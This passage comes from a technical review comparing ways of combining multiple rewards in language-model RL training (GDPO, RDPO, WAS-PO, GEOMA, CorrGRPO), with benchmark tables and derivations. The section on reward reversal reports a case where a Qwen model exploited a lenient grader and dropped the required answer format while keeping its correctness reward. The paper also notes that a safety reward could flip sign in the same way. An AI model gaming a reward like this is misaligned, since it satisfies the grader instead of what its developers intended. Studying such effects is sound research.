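Whitening gives the length reward more influence because the two rewards that oppose it overlap, and the whitened sum doesn't count both in full. If a response is one standard deviation above average on the length reward and half a standard deviation below average on each of the other two, GDPO's sum is 0, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it. The whitened sum is +0.40, so training makes such responses more likely.

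A developer who wants shorter text may welcome this, but whitening has made the model worse if the missing text contained things the reader needed.

The coefficients depend on the signs of the correlations. If the length reward instead had a correlation of +0.4 with both other rewards, as a gate might produce, the coefficients would be 0.77 for length and 0.69 for each of the others, so length would gain only a little relative to them. Meituan published the correlations as absolute values, which fit both cases.

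### RDPO's benchmark results

Bai and colleagues first tested the two parts of RDPO on a smaller model from the LongCat family. The table gives scores in percent. ArenaHard compares a model's answers with a reference model's, and FullStackBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test coding.

| Benchmark | GDPO | Quantile step only | Whitening only | RDPO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 78.6 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
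| AIME 2024 | 58.5 | 59.7 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 14.0 | 12.3 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 24.0 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 |
| FullStackBench | 55.9 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 83.5 | 85.4 | 84.2 | 85.4 |
| MBPP+ | 77.3 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 78.5 |

RDPO beats GDPO on six of the seven benchmarks, most clearly on IFEval, where it gains five points. Whitening alone raised IFEval by 2.8 points. Instruction-following prompts have only two rewards, so the 2.8-point gain can't come from removing double counting within those prompts. It could come from a different balance between tasks, from unequal variances or from chance.

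The creative writing results are harder to explain. Each step alone scored higher than GDPO, but the two together scored lower than either alone, and well below the 30.1% the model scored before training. Many of the other differences are small. For example, on the 164 problems in HumanEval+, the model trained with whitening alone solved one more than the model trained with GDPO.

The full-size LongCat-Flash run compares RDPO with GRPO and with the model before this training, again in percent.

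| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 86.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
| GuideBench (following guidelines) | 87.8 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| SOP-Maze (business procedures) | 37.8 | 34.8 | 38.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 86.3 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 66.4 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| MATH-500 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| WritingBench | 83.2 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 70.6 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
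| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 49.4 | 65.8 | 76.1 |
| FullStackBench | 65.1 | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 92.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| MBPP+ | 78.8 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.1 | 60.9 | 63.8 |

RDPO scores higher than GRPO on 12 of the 14 benchmarks, by wide margins on writing and ArenaHard. Its results on reasoning and coding are mixed. It trails GRPO on GPQA and FullStackBench, and its scores on AIME 2024 and HumanEval+ are slightly lower than before training.

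There was no GDPO run at this scale, so the gains over GRPO could come from normalizing each reward separately, from the quantile step or from whitening. The results also don't include response lengths, although three of the four tasks had a length reward.

### WAS-PO and the meaning of a weight

Olaleye and colleagues start from what a developer means by a reward weight. Let $w$ be the chosen weights, $\Sigma$ the correlation matrix and $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}A$ the whitened rewards. An ordinary weighted sum is then

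$$w^\top A = \left(\Sigma^{1/2} w\right)^\top z$$

so it doesn't apply $w$ to the whitened rewards. If correctness has a weight of 1, format has a weight of 0.5 and their correlation is 0.65, the weights on the whitened rewards are 1.11 and 0.82. Format then counts for 73% as much as correctness instead of 50%. WAS-PO whitens first and applies the chosen weights afterwards, $w^\top \Sigma^{-1/2} A$.

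Whether that is a correction depends on what the weights mean, as the paper says. A developer who means that one unit of format reward is worth half a unit of correctness reward wants the plain sum of raw rewards, with no correction for correlation. WAS-PO suits a developer who wants to weight the part of each reward that is separate from the others. A developer might also want each reward's covariance with the total to equal its weight, which requires the coefficients $\Sigma^{-1}w$. In the writing example, this would raise the coefficients to 1.88 for length and 1.09 for each of the other rewards, a stronger correction than whitening.

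WAS-PO also differs from GDPO by normalizing each reward over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group, so responses to easy prompts tend to get positive advantages. This second difference makes it harder to tell which effects come from whitening.

### When whitening reverses a reward

RDPO gives all rewards equal weight. With unequal weights, whitening can turn a positive weight into a negative coefficient. For two rewards with weights $a \geq b > 0$ and correlation $r$, the coefficients on the normalized rewards are

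$$v_a = \frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+r}} + \frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-r}}, \qquad v_b = \frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+r}} - \frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-r}}$$

As $r$ approaches 1, the term with $\sqrt{1-r}$ in its denominator grows without limit. The coefficient $v_b$ is negative exactly when

$$r > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

With weights of 1 and 0.5, the coefficient of the lower-weighted reward turns negative once the correlation exceeds 0.80. This threshold falls to 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3, and to 0.20 for weights of 1 and 0.1. For two equally weighted rewards the threshold is 1, so no reversal occurs. With three rewards, a reversal can occur even when the weights are equal. If one reward has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two others that are uncorrelated with each other, its coefficient is −1.21.

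If correctness has a weight of 1, format has a weight of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.95, removing the correlation gives correctness a coefficient of 1.66 and format a coefficient of −0.58. If two responses have the same correctness score, the better formatted one therefore gets the lower total reward.

The covariance between format and the total is still positive:

$$-0.58 + 0.95 \times 1.66 = 0.99$$

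Well-formatted responses are usually correct, and the large coefficient on correctness outweighs the penalty on format. The format reward should therefore rise under Lu and Jiang's covariance law, if format and correctness are positively correlated within each prompt.

It doesn't hold on prompts the model always solves. Correctness is constant there, so only the −0.58 is left, and the update makes well-formatted answers less likely. The running estimate can also be out of date. If the actual correlation falls below 0.35 while the estimate stays at 0.95, the covariance turns negative.

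Olaleye and colleagues saw such a reversal when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.3 on format. The format reward required a correct answer given in a set phrase or a box, so the two rewards initially had a correlation of about 0.98. At that value, the coefficients are 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format.

When a response had no box, the grader accepted its last number, so the model could drop the required format without lowering its correctness reward. The model did so, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500. The correlation had dropped to about 0.41 by step 50, but the running average changed too slowly to fall below the threshold of 0.55 before step 58. Accuracy rose to 80.6%, compared with 86.3% under GDPO, which also kept the format.

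The paper warns that the reward with the smaller weight in such a pair could be a safety reward, and advises whitening a safety reward only if its final weight can't go negative. It suggests merging near-duplicate rewards or setting negative coefficients to zero, which it did not test.

### Higher training reward, no held-out gain

The main WAS-PO experiments are on tool calling, with the gated rewards from the previous section. Training reward is the weighted total averaged over 500 steps, so its scale differs between rows. Held-out accuracy is the average accuracy reward on 500 other prompts.

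| Rewards | Training reward: GRPO / GDPO / WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy: GRPO / GDPO / WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.986 / 0.985 / 0.970 | 0.479 / 0.474 / 0.457 |
| Three | 1.013 / 1.089 / 1.130 | 0.397 / 0.446 / 0.438 |
| Four | 1.116 / 1.257 / 1.306 | 0.519 / 0.516 / 0.486 |

WAS-PO had a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs with three rewards and in all three pairs with four. On new prompts, however, it scored lower than GDPO in both settings. The difference was small with three rewards and could be chance. It was larger with four, but that comparison has only two runs per method.

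With two rewards, WAS-PO had a lower training reward than GDPO in every run. A control with batch-level normalization but no whitening scored 0.965 on three of the same random seeds, compared with 0.972 for WAS-PO, so the deficit probably comes from the change in normalization. Neither smoothing the correlation estimate differently nor sampling more rollouts per prompt eliminated the deficit.

Olaleye and colleagues did not run this control with three or four rewards, where WAS-PO did better. It is hard to attribute that gain to restoring the chosen weights, because whitening gave length a negative coefficient on average, while the measured total uses the original positive weights. Most of the four-reward gain came from more responses passing the gate, which raised every reward.

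One possible reason is that whitening put more relative weight on accuracy, which controls the gate. Another possible reason is that GDPO normalizes rewards within each group. If all four rollouts in a group pass, their length rewards are nearly equal, and GDPO scales the trivial differences up to the size of large ones. Normalizing over the batch keeps these differences small, and would do so without whitening.

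The near-duplicate rewards in these runs did not collapse as they had in mathematics. The length reward could hardly vary among responses that passed the gate, so the model had little to gain by pushing it down.

### GEOMA: whitening before a sum that penalizes imbalance

Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues, in *GEOMA*, also whiten the rewards, which they call covariance sphering, but then combine them with Nash welfare or SoftMin instead of a plain sum. Nash welfare multiplies the objectives' scores, so a low score on one drags down the whole product. SoftMin is a smooth version of taking the lowest score. *RVPO* (2026), which applies it to GDPO's normalized rewards without whitening, defines it for $M$ rewards as

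$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\right)$$

where $Z_j$ is a normalized reward and a larger $k$ puts more emphasis on the lowest one. With $k=1$, a response that scores 0 on both of two rewards gets 0. A response that scores +1 and −1 gets −0.43, although its mean is also 0.

Because SoftMin isn't linear, whitening the rewards first can change the ranking even with two rewards of equal variance. Whitening divides the difference between the two rewards by $\sqrt{1-r}$, where $r$ is their correlation. If the correlation is −0.58, scores of +1 and −1 become +0.80 and −0.80, and SoftMin gives −0.29 instead of −0.43. Whitening therefore reduces the penalty for an imbalance between rewards that normally trade off, such as brevity and completeness. With a correlation of +0.9, the same scores become +3.16 and −3.16 and SoftMin gives −2.47, a much larger penalty for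 an imbalance between rewards that normally agree.

Gupta and colleagues report that GEOMA beats GDPO on mathematics and tool calling, with an average accuracy gain of 1.5% and 1.5 times the token efficiency in mathematics. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't separate the effect of whitening from that of the second step. *RVPO* shows that a developer can use SoftMin without whitening.

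### CorrGRPO: the same sum with a different divisor

GRPO divides the centred total reward by its standard deviation, which contains all the covariances between rewards. Hu and colleagues replace those covariances with correlations, so that a reward with a large scale can't dominate the divisor. With developer weights already included in each reward $r_k$, the CorrGRPO advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{\sum_k \left(r_{k,j} - \bar r_k\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

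In the invented group from the first section, the divisor rises from 0.50 to 0.92. The advantage of the short correct answer falls from +1.50 to +0.82, and the advantages of the other three rise from −0.50 to −0.27. The long correct answers still get the same advantage as the short wrong one.

CorrGRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by the same positive factor, so the direction of the group's gradient doesn't change. Hu and colleagues prove that this also holds with GRPO's clipping. CorrGRPO can therefore change only how much each prompt contributes to the update and how much weight rewards have relative to the separate penalty for drifting from the original model.

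For two rewards with standard deviations of 1, the divisor is $\sqrt{2(1+r)}$. Whitening makes the same correction, apart from the constant $\sqrt{2}$. CorrGRPO computes the correction separately for each prompt, while RDPO uses a running average.

The table adds CorrGRPO to the earlier comparison of GRPO and GDPO on code with seven rewards. Average pass rates are percentages across four benchmarks. The last three columns show the number of problems solved out of 228 in a test set from LeetCode, which is also the source of the training problems.

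| Model size | Average: GRPO | Average: GDPO | Average: CorrGRPO | LeetCode: GRPO | LeetCode: GDPO | LeetCode: CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 | 15 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 billion | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 | 28 | 25 | 33 |
| 7 billion | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 | 36 | 37 | 55 |

CorrGRPO has the highest average at every model size, with a large gain on LeetCode for the largest model. But with the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of its LeetCode programs that ran without errors was 4.8 points below GRPO's and 3.5 points below GDPO's. On tool calling, Hu and colleagues compared it only with GRPO, and its overall average was 1.8 to 2.7 points higher.

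The source of the gain is less clear, because CorrGRPO also removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With a single reward, its divisor would be 1. The code rewards add up to at most 1.5, so GRPO's divisor is at most about 0.8 in groups of eight. If all seven rewards vary and are uncorrelated, CorrGRPO divides by 2.65, and by more if they are positively correlated. Its advantages are then less than a third the size of GRPO's.

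Smaller advantages make the drift penalty relatively stronger, which could explain why Hu and colleagues saw the model's outputs stay more varied during training. They attribute part of the improvement to that variety.

Their simplest experiment also suggests that correlation has little effect. It used only two code rewards, one for running without errors and one for passing all tests. The share of programs that ran without errors stayed near 94%, while the share that passed all tests rose from about 36% to 54%. The formula for nested rewards then gives a correlation that rises from 0.19 to 0.27, and this rise increases the divisor by 3%. Correlations within individual groups may have varied more.

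Hu and colleagues also point out that duplicating a reward doesn't double CorrGRPO's advantage. The same is true of GRPO, because duplication doubles both its numerator and its divisor. When they added their divisor to GDPO's final step, the average on code fell from 48.9% to 48.2%. GDPO had already given the rewards similar scales, so the new divisor had little left to correct.

### Is shared variation redundancy or evidence?

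Whitening gives less weight to what rewards have in common. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) argues for this in rubrics, where several criteria that describe the same property give a response repeated credit for it. But two rewards may also be correlated because both are higher for good responses, and that correlation is useful to keep.

Two rewards can have the same correlation whether they share a useful signal or a bias, so the correlation alone can't show whether to remove it before adding them. Suppose each reward is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, and the two rewards have a correlation of 0.6. If the shared part is the quality that the developer wants and the separate parts are noise, adding the rewards helps, because each has a correlation of 0.77 with quality and their sum has a correlation of 0.87. If the shared part is instead a bias, such as a preference for long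 answers, it makes up 60% of each reward's variance and 75% of the sum's.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for whitening in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They used rubrics to predict which of two responses was better, and whitened the criteria before adding them. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy on 350 pairs from JudgeBench was 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with weights chosen by a language model and 73.3% with whitening. On 10,200 human preferences, the figures were 71.2%, 72.6% and 73.7%.

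Their theory concerns correlated noise. It assumes that every criterion points in the right direction on average, and bounds the chance of a wrong verdict by an expression that shrinks as

$$\frac{\left(w^\top \mu\right)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

grows, where $\mu$ holds the strength of each criterion's signal and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. In practice they estimate the covariance without knowing which response is better, so the estimate mixes noise with signal.

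Whitening can underweight the most informative reward. Suppose three rewards have correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 with true quality and are otherwise independent. The best reward also correlates most with the other two, so whitening gives it a coefficient of 0.65 and the others 0.75. The ideal weights would give it about five times as much weight as each of the others. In this example, whitening lowers the sum's correlation with quality only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86. Ideal weights would raise it to 0.92, but finding them requires outside information about quality.

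Results from training point the opposite way from the judging results. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares every pair of rollouts on each criterion and rewards a rollout for being close to the best observed results and far from the worst. Qwen3-8B trained with ordinary distances averaged 63.0 out of 100 on four open-ended benchmarks. When the distances were adjusted for covariance, which is equivalent to measuring them after whitening, it averaged 61.1. The paper's explanation is that whitening plays down quality that the criteria share and emphasizes the peculiarities of each one.

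*MatrixReward* still discounts overlapping criteria. It multiplies a criterion's spread by the sum of $1-\rho$ over the other criteria, and blends the result with weights set in advance. Using only the preset weights gave 60.2, and a rule that ignored correlation gave 61.5. Unlike whitening, the discount can lower a criterion's weight but can't make it negative. The two findings are compatible because a mild discount for overlap may help where full whitening goes too far. The comparisons come from one training setup and one judging model, so the differences of one or two points are tentative.

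A criterion can be highly correlated with others and still be needed. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria had an average correlation of about 0.60 over 210 attempts, which suggests they measure two or three underlying qualities. Yet every criterion contributed to the decision to accept or reject work, three of them mainly by blocking work that fell below a threshold. A serious fault can matter even when it is too rare to affect the correlations much.

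The gate in a gated length reward creates the overlap with the correctness reward, so that overlap is redundancy. Whitening leaves it in place when the two rewards have equal weight and equal variance. Peng and colleagues remove it by comparing lengths among correct answers, which doesn't require estimating the correlation.
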